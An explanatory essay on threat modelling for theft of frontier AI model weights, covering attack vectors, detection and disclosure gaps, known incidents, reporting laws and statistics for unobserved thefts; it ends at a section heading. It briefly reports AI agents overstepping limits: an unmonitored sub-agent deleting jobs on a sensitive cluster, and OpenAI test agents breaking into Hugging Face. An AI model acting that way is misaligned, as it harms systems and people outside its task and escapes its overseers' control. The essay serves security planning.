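# Threat Modelling for the Theft of AI Model Weights When Most Intrusions Stay Hidden

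## What model weights are and what a threat model does

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. A language model is essentially a long series of multiplications and additions that a computer performs on text after converting it into numbers. The weights are the values the computer multiplies by. The arrangement of the operations is called the model's architecture, and engineers choose it before training begins. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. The final weights are stored in files, which take up terabytes for the largest models. Anyone with these files, the software to run them and enough computing power has a working copy of the model.

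Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private. A threat model is a structured account of whom they need to protect the weights from, which routes a thief might take, and how much to spend on blocking each route. Security staff usually build one from records of past intrusions, but those records are poorest for the attackers who could do the most damage.

### Why a copy is worth stealing

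In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) focused on weights because they combine everything that is expensive about building a model: computing power, training data, and researchers' improvements in method. A rival would have to pay for all of this to produce equivalent weights, but a thief would not. RAND's figures are now old, but they show how much more it costs to train a model than to run it. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a large model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words, about four tokens to every three words). At that rate, the money that trained GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

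A thief also needs the architecture and some skill in machine learning. RAND suggests that an attacker might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, said in a podcast interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that this is not always fully possible, but he called the remaining needs "fairly small potatoes". *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for protecting weights in the memory of AI chips, points out that a competitor could then serve the stolen model to customers at negligible marginal cost. The same paper notes that training tends to happen on tightly controlled, purpose-built clusters, whereas a model in daily use is more exposed because it runs from the same unchanged weights on rented chips and in shared data centres, often in many places at once.

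Thieves may want model weights for more than money, because stealing them also provides a way around the developer's safeguards against misuse. Developers monitor the requests that customers send through the API, the online interface to the model, and train the model to refuse harmful ones. A thief who runs the model on private machines sends the developer no requests to monitor, and can remove the refusals with further training. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for AI security, a thief could also redistribute the modified model at scale, allowing many more people to misuse it than could have stolen it.

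How long the copy keeps its value depends on the thief's purpose. For a country competing to have the most capable models, a stolen model loses value as newer ones appear, although Nevo thinks it might still give the country years of advantage. Newer models matter less to a thief who wants to misuse the copy. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it can still do so after its developer releases a better one.

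AI developers have other secrets worth stealing, above all their training methods. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study of those methods (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a stolen weight file gives the thief "immediate, deployable capability", while a training method helps with every later model but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. The methods are in some respects more valuable than the weights, but they are also harder to protect because they are spread across conversations, documents and people's memories. Weights are large files, and most of the people who use them never need to read or copy the whole set, which is one reason RAND thought defending them was tractable.

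### What a theft leaves behind

A thief steals model weights by copying them. The developer's files stay in place and the service keeps running, so the developer learns of the theft only if someone notices traces of the intrusion or the copy turns up elsewhere.

The developer also cannot undo the theft, because it cannot cancel a file on somebody else's disk the way it can cancel a stolen password. In 2024 an employee of a customer of the French AI company Mistral anonymously uploaded Mistral's Miqu model to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Meta's Llama had leaked in much the same way a year earlier. Nevo does not regard either case as a serious security failure, because Mistral had been giving Miqu to customers fairly freely and Meta had meant to publish Llama anyway. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how a thief would reach a closely guarded model, but they are better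 evidence about recovery, since neither company got its model back.

Ordinary security planning relies heavily on recovery, such as restoring files from backup, reissuing cards and compensating customers. Most of these measures don't help once model weights are stolen. A developer can still try to limit the harm after a theft, but its plan has to focus almost entirely on preventing the theft.

### The parts of a threat model

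A threat model lists an asset, the attackers who might want it and the routes they could take. For each attack, it includes a defence and estimates of how likely the attack is and how much harm it would do. Suppose a company of thirty people owns one valuable model. Its head of security writes down two threats, with figures invented for this example.

| Part | Threat from outside | Threat from inside |
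|---|---|---|
| Asset | The weight file | The weight file |
| Attacker | A criminal group | An engineer who has taken a bribe |
| Route | A password obtained by deceit | The engineer's own permitted access |
| Likelihood in a year | 10% | 2% |
| Harm | $20 million | $20 million |
| Defence | A physical key that staff need to log in | An interface that runs the model without letting staff read the file |

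Multiplying likelihood by harm gives an expected loss of $2 million a year from the criminals and $400,000 from the engineer. If physical keys cut the likelihood for the criminals to 1%, they save $1.8 million a year and are worth buying if they cost less than that. They don't reduce the risk from the engineer, who has a key. Nevo describes security as roughly a weakest-link game, where the most important route to close is the least protected one. Leaving a route out of the table is therefore a worse mistake than making a rough estimate in one of its cells.

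The $20 million in the harm row covers only the company's own loss. If the model could help a terrorist group, most of the harm would fall on people who have no say in the company's security budget, so a plan that makes sense for the shareholders could be far too weak to protect everyone else. RAND gives this as a reason why security teams should not settle their threat models entirely in private.

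Each entry in the route row is an attack vector, meaning a distinct method that brings an attacker closer to the weights. An attacker usually needs more than one. For example, an intruder might use a stolen password to enter an employee's account and then a software flaw to reach the server that holds the weights. RAND therefore counts a vector as successful if it contributes directly to the theft, even if the attacker needs others to finish. RAND's list also includes vectors that need not involve computers, such as bribery and burglary. The last step is exfiltration, which means moving the copy out of the developer's systems. The size of the files helps the defender here, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to spot or block than a short message.

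An insider is someone with legitimate access who misuses it, willingly or under pressure. To show how quickly this risk grows as more people get access, Nevo imagines a chief executive who lets fifty employees read the weights and is 98% confident that each of them would not steal them. The chance that none of the fifty steals the weights is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one theft is about 64%. With five employees, that chance drops to about 10%. The 98% figure is hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that each employee acts independently of the others. Still, the example explains why advice on protecting weights so often begins with reducing the number of people who can read them.

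Software flaws offer another way past the outer defences. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed. Defenders try to allow for such flaws by using several layers of protection. If each of three layers fails against one attempt in ten, and the failures are independent, then one attempt in a thousand gets through. Nevo argues that this reasoning works against an attacker who has one or two zero-days, but that all three layers may fail together against an attacker who has fifty or a hundred, spread across the products the company relies on.

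The attackers most likely to have that many are state-sponsored, meaning they work for a government or take its direction or money. Such a group can have hundreds of staff and legal protection at home. Governments can also collect flaws in ways that no criminal can match. Nevo cites Chinese regulations that require researchers and companies with a presence in the country to report the flaws they find to the state, which, Nevo says, passes them to its own hacking units. These advantages make it unreliable to dismiss an attack because it looks too expensive, a common shortcut in threat modelling. RAND observes that a state that has already paid for its tools can reuse them for far less than it would cost to develop them from scratch.

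### Theft, release and distillation

Some developers publish their weights on purpose. The result for the public may look the same as after a leak, since anyone can download the model, remove its safeguards and run it, and the developer cannot take it back. But in a deliberate release the developer makes the decision and can weigh the risks first, and guarding particular copies is pointless once the weights are public. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates theft and leakage from intentional release. Llama was a close case. Meta intended to publish it, but someone put it online before Meta had chosen to, so it counts as a leak.

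Distillation means training one model on the answers a stronger model gives to a very large number of questions. In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes the aim as capturing a model's outputs and reasoning to train a different model.

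The difference between distillation and weight theft matters for planning. A distiller pays for a training run and gets new weights that imitate some of the original model's abilities, without copying the original file. RAND includes distillation among its attack vectors because its scope covers "mimicry" of the weights as well as copying. But the defences have little in common. Securing the weight file does not prevent distillation, which a developer fights by examining customers' accounts and the pattern of their questions, and can do so while it is going on. Evidence that distillation is widespread therefore shows what some companies want, but rather little about whether anyone can gain access to the weights themselves.

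### A shared vocabulary and a missing record

Most AI developers, and the officials who deal with them, now discuss the security of model weights in terms from RAND's 2024 study. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attackers' operations, attack routes and levels of protection into numbered classes. It wanted AI developers and policymakers to have "a shared language", so that when a company promised a certain level of security, both sides would know which attackers it was supposed to stop.

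The terms have spread to developers' policies and the press. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of twelve developers and lists the security of model weights among their common elements. *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) notes a developer whose recommended security levels map directly to RAND's. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Anthropic disputes the assessments, saying that RAND made them without access to its internal systems.

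Planners still have to estimate the numbers they put on a common scale. In the invented example, the company could have based its 10% for a stolen password on experience, since Nevo says that defenders see tens of thousands of amateur and opportunistic attacks every year, and annual reports track the trends. If the table had a third column for a foreign intelligence service with a stock of zero-days, the harm would probably be the largest of the three, but the company would have almost no data for estimating the likelihood. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. RAND concludes that a planner who counts only detected operations will systematically underestimate how feasible the advanced routes are and how often attackers use them.

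## Which intrusions become public and which stay hidden

For an intrusion at an AI developer to become public, someone has to notice it, work out what the intruder did, tell people outside the security team and publish an account. Most intrusions never get through all these steps, and intrusions by states get through them less often than those by criminals. A planner who relies on the public record will therefore underestimate both the number of intrusions and the share carried out by states.

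### From break-in to publication

Whether an intrusion is noticed depends partly on how the attacker works. Amateurs and opportunists try the same technique on thousands of targets, and their failed attempts give security teams plenty of warning. A state group can spend months preparing a single attempt and may enter through a supplier whose systems the developer does not monitor, so the developer may have no warning before the intrusion begins.

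Detection is easier when the attacker wants attention. A ransomware gang, which locks a victim's files and demands money, has to contact the victim to get paid, but a spy has no reason to. Damage can also reveal an intruder, but copying a file does no damage. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, describes an accident at the company that came to light through the damage it did. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started several sub-agents, which Anthropic did not monitor either, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone, a clue they would not have had if the sub-agent had only read files.

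A security team that finds an intruder needs records to work out what happened. In April 2026, Anthropic discovered that a setting had switched off its biological-weapons filters for about 50,000 outside contractors for eleven months. The same setting had switched off the logging of whatever the filters would have caught. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how the company had to run a newer model over the stored conversations to find out what it had missed. This was a failed safeguard, not an intrusion, and Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse. But it concluded that "there is an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", which applies to security generally. Anthropic still had the conversations to check, whereas an investigator who finds traces of a year-old intrusion often has no comparable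 records and may never learn whether the intruder reached the weights.

Skilled attackers use ordinary system administration tools, delete logs and work through other people's computers, so that their activity looks like routine maintenance or the work of a lone criminal. The developer may then close the case as minor.

Whether a developer reports an intrusion depends on how serious the developer thinks it is and on what the law requires. The developer has commercial reasons to stay silent, since customers may leave and other attackers may try the same route. When a state is involved, the developer is more likely to talk to an intelligence agency, which may ask it to keep quiet so that the intruders do not learn that someone is watching them. An agency that discovered the intrusion by spying on the intruders has even more reason to keep it secret.

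A company may document an incident internally and still not publish it. Anthropic asked an instance of its model Claude to review a draft of the August risk report against internal documents. The Next Web reports that Claude criticised the company for removing one incident entirely from the public version, and that it considered the incident among the most informative and thought Anthropic could have published it in abstract form. The incident concerned the behaviour of AI models, but a company has at least as much reason to withhold the details of a break-in. Security firms publish a good deal about state-sponsored groups but usually don't name the victims, so outsiders may not learn which AI developers a campaign reached, even when the campaign is well documented.

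Modest disadvantages at each stage multiply into a large one. The figures below are invented, and they combine understanding, reporting and publication into one step called disclosure.

| | Criminals | States |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions in a year | 100 | 20 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 20% |
| Intrusions that defenders detect | 60 | 4 |
| Disclosure rate after detection | 50% | 10% |
| Intrusions in the public record | 30 | 0.4 |

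States carry out 20 of the 120 intrusions (17%) but account for only 0.4 of the 30.4 in the public record (1.3%). A criminal intrusion has a 30% chance of becoming public, 15 times the 2% chance for a state intrusion. State intrusions are a third as likely to be detected and, once detected, a fifth as likely to be disclosed. Their 10% disclosure rate after detection follows if defenders understand half of the state intrusions they detect, report half of those to someone outside, and see two-fifths of those published.

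The expected number of cases in the public record would also be 0.4 if states carried out 40 intrusions a year and defenders detected only 10% of them. A planner cannot distinguish the two scenarios by counting public cases more carefully, and needs separate evidence about the detection and disclosure rates.

The best available evidence on those rates is what national security experts told RAND about state attacks that never became public. Outsiders cannot check this testimony, and it probably comes from only a few people, since RAND interviewed six government specialists in information security. But these people were in a position to know, and they could speak only of attacks that someone had detected or that their own side had carried out. Attacks that nobody on their side knew about would make the hidden share larger still. RAND normally looked for evidence that an attack vector had worked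 in the real world before listing it, but for a small number of advanced vectors it accepted the word of several experts that states had used them, because no evidence was public.

### The public record for AI developers

According to Bengio and colleagues, no theft of a leading developer's model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025, although other breaches had been reported. The best-known incidents of 2026 have not changed that. The public record does include a handful of leaks, one theft of trade secrets and some unauthorised access.

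| Case | What outsiders obtained | When | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama | Model weights | March 2023 | The leaker posted the files |
| Mistral, Miqu | Model weights | January 2024 | The leaker posted the files |
| OpenAI, staff forum | Discussions of the design of its technology | Early 2023 | Press reports in July 2024 |
| Google, Linwei Ding | Files on AI chips and data-centre software | May 2022 to April 2023 | An indictment in March 2024 |
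| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Use of a restricted model | April 2026 | A press report in April 2026 |

RAND counted "at least one known case (and arguably two)", Llama and Miqu, in which a model among the most capable of its time leaked irreversibly. In both cases, the person who took the weights wanted everyone to have them, so the leak became public without the developer detecting, investigating or disclosing anything. Thieves who wanted to keep the weights to themselves would not announce the theft, so these two cases show little about how often such thieves succeed.

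The OpenAI case took longer to come out. An intruder got into an online forum where staff discussed the company's products and technologies. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024), OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but not the public, saying that the intruder had taken no customer or partner data and appeared to be an individual without government ties. The New York Times, which broke the story more than a year later, reported that the company had not told the FBI either. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an employee, was worried about the company's defences and objected that a state such as China could have got in just as easily. Other AI developers might also have learned from the intrusion, but they had no way of hearing about it.

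The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, shows that a company can detect a suspicious upload well before it understands how much was taken. US prosecutors said that Ding uploaded more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account over about a year without being caught by Google's monitoring. According to the indictment, Google noticed a later upload in December 2023, but Ding told an investigator that the files were meant as evidence of work done at the company and signed a statement denying having kept any copies. Google searched Ding's past network activity and found the earlier uploads only after learning, later that month, that Ding had presented a start-up to investors in Beijing as its chief executive. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The files concerned the infrastructure for training and running models,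 not the weights. The public knows so much about the theft because Ding lived in California and prosecutors could take the case to trial, which seldom happens with government hackers working from abroad.

Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was skilled at hacking. On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day Anthropic announced the limited release, and had used the model regularly since. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), one of them worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. It reported that the group combined this person's credentials with details from a breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to help train AI. Fortune (2026) added that those details concerned Anthropic's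 past practices and helped the group guess where the model was. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the Mercor breach to a compromised open-source tool, LiteLLM. Few threat models that started from Anthropic's own systems would have included this chain of events.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes an intrusion that the company confirmed after an outside tip in April. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a code that gives a program access to a model. The access lasted several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic cut it off within 90 minutes of learning about it. The company says nobody took weights or reached customer data.

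These are probably two descriptions of one event. Both involve contractors and a vendor's environment in the same month, and Bloomberg's story appeared two weeks after Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, which matches the two weeks in the risk report. Fortune's article, following Bloomberg, says that the group still had access, so the outside tip could have been a journalist's request for comment. But the press reports describe a forum whose members used one person's credentials and guessed the model's location, while the risk report describes several contractors, a software flaw and a key. ai.rud.is and The Next Web both summarise the risk report, but neither connects it with the forum. Until someone establishes whether the two accounts describe the same event, a planner should not count them as independent cases, because with so few known cases, counting one twice would make contractors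 look considerably more dangerous.

In both versions, Anthropic learned of the access from outside. The forum group had stuck to harmless tasks such as building websites, which, according to Tom's Hardware, was meant to keep the company from noticing. Anthropic could still end the access in both versions because the model had never left the servers. The 90-minute response would have done little against someone who had copied the weights two weeks earlier.

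Distillation attacks and older espionage cases are easier to document than weight theft. Distillation has to pass through a developer's customer accounts, which leave records, and this may be part of why US agencies could name six companies in the warning that eSecurity Planet reported. Older espionage cases sometimes become clear decades later, when governments open their archives, but the public record of weight theft does not yet have account records or opened archives to draw on.

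### How long intruders stay

Dwell time, the time between an attacker's entry and the discovery of the intrusion, is the most widely published measure of how well defenders detect intruders. The usual source is *M-Trends*, a yearly report by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant. Its 2026 edition gives a global median of 14 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 days the year before. The median for espionage cases was 122 days.

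How long an intrusion stays hidden depends largely on who reveals it. In Mandiant's cases from 2024, the median time from intrusion to discovery was 5 days when the attackers announced it themselves, usually to demand a ransom, 10 days when the victim's own staff found it, and 26 days when another outsider, such as the police or a security company, told the victim. In 57% of the cases, the victim first heard from an outsider, counting the attackers. Weight thieves have no reason to announce themselves, so the 5-day figure doesn't apply to them, but the cases behind it lower the overall median.

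Google's work on BRICKSTORM gives a better idea of what a patient intruder can do. BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a hidden program that lets an intruder return at will, and Google attributes its use to suspected Chinese espionage groups. In September 2025 Google reported that these groups had stayed undetected for an average of 393 days in the networks of US organisations, including law firms, software providers and technology companies. They put the backdoor on network appliances and similar equipment that cannot run the usual monitoring software. Many intrusions had lasted longer than the victims kept their logs, so investigators could not tell how the intruders had got in. The groups also avoided using the same internet addresses against different victims, so one victim's discovery did little to help the others. In December 2025, US and Canadian agencies described a case in which the intruders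 had kept their access from April 2024 until at least September 2025.

The figure of 393 days is a mean, which a few very long intrusions can raise a good deal, so it is not directly comparable with Mandiant's medians. A more serious problem is that all these figures leave out intrusions that nobody discovered, because dwell time is counted up to discovery. Suppose that ten intruders enter a company's network and the company finds six of them, after 3, 8, 12, 16, 40 and 390 days. The median for these six is 14 days, which the company might reasonably report. If the four it never found stayed longer than any of the others, the median for all ten would be 215 days.

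Average dwell time can rise because defenders have become better at finding intruders. After investigating BRICKSTORM, Mandiant released a tool that helps organisations look for it, and each year-old intrusion the tool uncovers raises the average. The average can also fall because defenders catch criminals sooner, even if they miss as many spies as before. For a threat model of weight theft, the BRICKSTORM cases are useful mainly as proof that skilled groups can stay inside technology companies for a year or more. They do not show what share of such groups defenders eventually catch.

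AI developers can be slow to notice serious events, even when the activity starts on their own machines. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not know until a week later, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

### What the reporting rules require

Laws can improve the public record by making companies report intrusions they would rather keep quiet. Traditional breach-notification laws don't help much with weight theft, because they protect personal data, which model weights usually are not. Four newer sets of rules come closer to requiring such reports.

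| Rules | Must a developer report a theft that injures nobody? | Recipient | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | A yearly summary without names |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Apparently not | A state oversight office | 72 hours | A yearly report by the office |
| EU code of practice | Yes, if the developer has signed | The European Commission's AI Office | 5 days from awareness | Normally nothing |
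| US securities rules | Yes, if it matters to investors | Investors | 4 business days from finding that it matters | The company's filing |

California's law has been in force since January 2026 and applies to developers of the models that take the most computation to train. It requires them to report "critical safety incidents", which include unauthorised access to model weights, or their modification or exfiltration, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would have no duty under this provision to report it. Developers have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, about an incident that creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a theft counts as an incident only if it has already caused death or injury.

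That condition makes the law a poor source of warnings. Someone who steals a model to make a weapon may need months to use it, and the authorities could spend that time preparing if they knew of the theft, but the duty to report may begin only once the harm has happened. The duty also depends on someone connecting the injury with the stolen copy, which would be difficult if the thief ran the model on private machines. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year, which will give planners some idea of how many incidents there were but probably very little about how any intruder got in. This secrecy has a benefit, since developers will write franker reports if competitors and attackers cannot read them. But other developers will learn little from the reports unless the office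 passes on the details in private.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was broader than California's law. It counted theft of a model's weights as a safety incident if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", which would have covered many thefts before anyone was hurt. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's law. The amended Act adopted most of California's definitions, apparently including the requirement that the theft result in death or injury. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, but it doesn't apply to incidents outside the definition.

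The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest in covering theft itself. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, which it defines by their consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. The code, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, adds serious cybersecurity breaches, explicitly including the exfiltration of model weights. Signatories must send the AI Office a first report within five days of becoming aware of such a breach, and update it until the breach is resolved. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, while Meta declined. Because the reports are confidential, the code could give the AI Office a much better record of breaches than anyone else has, but it would not improve the public record.

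Of the four, only US securities law requires companies to tell the public about particular incidents. A company that sells shares on US markets must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The theft of a flagship model would often meet that test, since the model may be the most valuable thing the company owns. But the company itself decides whether the incident is material, and it might argue that a thief who never competes with it has not hurt its business. The filing can omit technical details that would hamper the company's response.

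Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta already have to follow this rule. Anthropic was still a private company when outsiders got access to Mythos Preview. On 26 October 2026 it submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before offering shares to the public, and it would have to disclose material incidents once the registration takes effect. The US Attorney General can delay a company's disclosure by finding that it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. Theft by a foreign intelligence service is more likely to lead to such a finding than theft by criminals, so state intrusions may stay hidden for longer even under the most public of these rules.

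None of the five known cases would clearly have required a report under California's definition, even if the law had been in force at the time. The Llama and Miqu leaks involved weights, but neither is known to have caused a death or injury. The intruder at OpenAI and Linwei Ding took other secrets, and the users of Mythos Preview gained access to the model but, as far as anyone has reported, not to its weights. The EU code would probably have covered a leak like those of Llama and Miqu if the model had been capable enough to fall under it. It is less clear whether the code would have covered the forum intrusion at OpenAI, because that would depend on whether the AI Office regarded the loss of internal discussions as a serious breach related to a model.

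Better rules could change this, for instance by dropping the condition of injury and requiring regulators to publish how each theft happened. They would still depend on detection, because every deadline in the table starts when the company discovers the incident, becomes aware of it or decides that it is important. In the invented example, a law that made every victim disclose every intrusion it detected would put 60 criminal intrusions and 4 state intrusions on the record. The states' share of the record would rise from 1.3% to about 6%, but their true share of all intrusions was 17%.

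## What the absence of known thefts can tell a defender

No one has publicly confirmed a theft of model weights at a leading company. How strongly this suggests that such thefts are rare depends on two quantities. One is T, the number of developer-years that the record covers, so that five developers over four years make 20. The other is q, the chance that a theft in those years would by now have passed through every stage from detection to publication. Similarly, when a drug trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and how many patients they studied for how long.

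The public count of thefts is still zero only for the finished flagship models of leading developers. That count leaves out the leaks of Llama and Miqu and the breaches of Fireworks AI, a company that runs and trains models for other businesses. Criminals broke into Fireworks twice in October 2026, the second time through a cloud provider that hosted its development machines. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that they wanted access tokens to resell, but that the data they reached included unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers. *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) also lists weights. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) mentions only "datasets and other AI-related data", so a planner who relied on that account would not have known that weights were involved.

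### How high the rate could be

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a rule for surgeons who report operations without a death or complication. After n operations without a given complication, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/n. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without the complication can therefore put its risk below about 1%, but not at zero.

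The rule comes from finding the largest risk at which a clean record is still plausible. If each operation has a probability π of going wrong, the chance that n in a row go well is (1 − π)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* sets this chance to 5% and solves for π. For 300 operations, π is 0.99%.

Thefts don't come in numbered trials like operations, so the version for model weights uses a yearly rate, λ, and has to allow for thefts that stay hidden:

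1. If each developer suffers λ thefts a year on average, T developer-years contain λT thefts on average.
2. A share q of them become public, so the expected number of public thefts is qλT.
3. If thefts happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none is e^(−qλT).
4. This chance is 5% when qλT is about 3. The upper bound on λ is therefore about 3/(qT).

With T = 20, the bound depends on q as follows.

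| Chance that a theft is public by now (q) | Upper bound on thefts per developer per year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 15 |

If every theft became public, twenty developer-years without a known theft would be good evidence that each developer loses its weights less than about once in seven years. If only one theft in ten became public, the same record would be compatible with three thefts every two years at each developer. The figure of 15 a year is hard to believe, but the reasons for doubting it have to come from other evidence.

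The bound is easy to mistake for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, which gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the reaction rate. The old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients. The new agent's bound is twelve times that rate only because 167 patients are too few to rule out higher rates, and nothing in the data suggests that the new agent is worse. Similarly, a developer founded a year ago would have a bound of three thefts a year even if q were 1.

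*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the rule's pessimism compounds when people combine several probabilities. RAND lists 38 attack vectors. The record contains no thefts by any of them, so with q = 1 and T = 20, the bound for all 38 together is 0.15 thefts per developer per year. A planner who calculated that bound separately for each vector and added the results would get 5.7.

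Pessimism about the false-alarm rate can also make a defender complacent about theft. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The chance that she had the disorder was 1.8% using the upper bound for the false-alarm rate, and 5.3% using the best estimate. Similarly, a security team whose alarm has never misfired may dismiss a real theft if it assumes the highest false-alarm rate that its records allow.

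### What silence means for one developer

A single developer may care less about the yearly rate than about whether someone has already stolen its weights. Suppose its security team initially thinks there is a 20% chance that this has happened. The table uses a thousand imaginary developers in the same position to show what the team should believe after seeing no sign of a theft.

| | q = 0.9 | q = 0.1 |
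|---|---|---|
| Developers with a theft | 200 | 200 |
| Thefts now public | 180 | 20 |
| Thefts still hidden | 20 | 180 |
| Developers without a theft | 800 | 800 |
| Share of silent cases with a theft | 20 of 820 (2.4%) | 180 of 980 (18.4%) |

In general, if a theft has prior probability p and would become known with probability q, its probability when no theft is reported is p(1 − q)/(1 − pq). The numerator is the chance that a theft happened and stayed hidden. The denominator is the chance that no theft is reported, whether or not one happened, assuming no false reports. *Missing data as data* makes the same point with burglaries. If nobody reports one in a survey, a city can be more confident that there were none when 99% of residents have answered than when 10% have.

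The team probably doesn't know q, the probability that it would detect a theft. If it thinks 0.9 and 0.1 are equally likely, detecting no theft lowers the probability that one happened from 20% to 11%. It also raises the probability that q is 0.1 from 50% to 54%, because detecting no theft is slightly more likely when detection is poor.

Whatever the value of q, the result is never higher than p. Poor detection can stop the estimate from falling, but someone who raises it because the lack of evidence suggests an especially skilled thief has made an arithmetic mistake.

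### Why waiting does not settle the question

A defender cannot tell from a longer record whether thefts are common but mostly hidden or rare but visible, because the expected number of public thefts depends only on the product qλ, where λ is the rate of theft and q is the chance that a theft becomes public. If each developer suffers 0.05 thefts a year and all of them become public, a planner should expect one public theft in 20 developer-years and five in 100. The expected numbers are the same if each developer suffers 0.5 thefts a year and a tenth of them become public.

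The formula also uses a single value for q, although older thefts have had more time to become public. Suppose that five developers have operated for four years, and that the chance of a theft being public by now is 40% for thefts in the first year, 30% for the second, 20% for the third and 10% for the latest. The 20 developer-years then provide only as much evidence as five with perfect detection, and the bound on the average rate is 0.6 thefts per developer per year. For the latest year alone, the bound is six. Models were also most capable and most worth stealing in that year, so assuming a constant rate is probably too optimistic.

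A spy can keep q low for years by using the copy discreetly. *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* argues that a state such as Russia would not make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices. Banerjee allows a possible exception for a model that was not yet public and performed unusually well for its price. A state that uses the copy privately gives up little income and may keep its access to the developer's systems, which it could use again when the developer finishes a better model.

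### Evidence that could move q

To estimate q, a planner needs a list of thefts from a source other than the victims, and can then check what share of them were already public. If a defector from a foreign hacking unit named ten thefts and one was already public, the best estimate of q would be 10%. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval would run from under 1% to about 45%. The defector might also exaggerate, or know only about operations that went well.

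Leaked documents are harder to embellish after the fact. RAND cites a 2013 Washington Post report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, a figure from files leaked by Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor. The figure covers many kinds of operations, so estimating q for theft from it would require finding out what each one took and whether the victim ever disclosed it. Still, the leak shows that outsiders sometimes obtain the attackers' own count, in this case within two years.

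An offer to sell stolen weights would reveal the theft, and the developer could check the claim by comparing the seller's sample with its own file. The absence of such offers is some evidence against theft by people who want to sell, but hardly any against theft by intelligence services.

A rival model that closely matches the original is more ambiguous evidence, because distillation can produce similar answers without any theft. Distillation is also a ready explanation, since eSecurity Planet has reported accusations of it against six Chinese companies. If a match is only 1.1 times as likely after a theft as without one, it raises a 20% probability of theft to just under 22%. Matching numbers in the two weight files would be far stronger evidence, as would finding a watermark, a pattern the developer had hidden in its weights. Either test requires access to the rival's weight file.

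### The charge that hidden thefts can justify any fear
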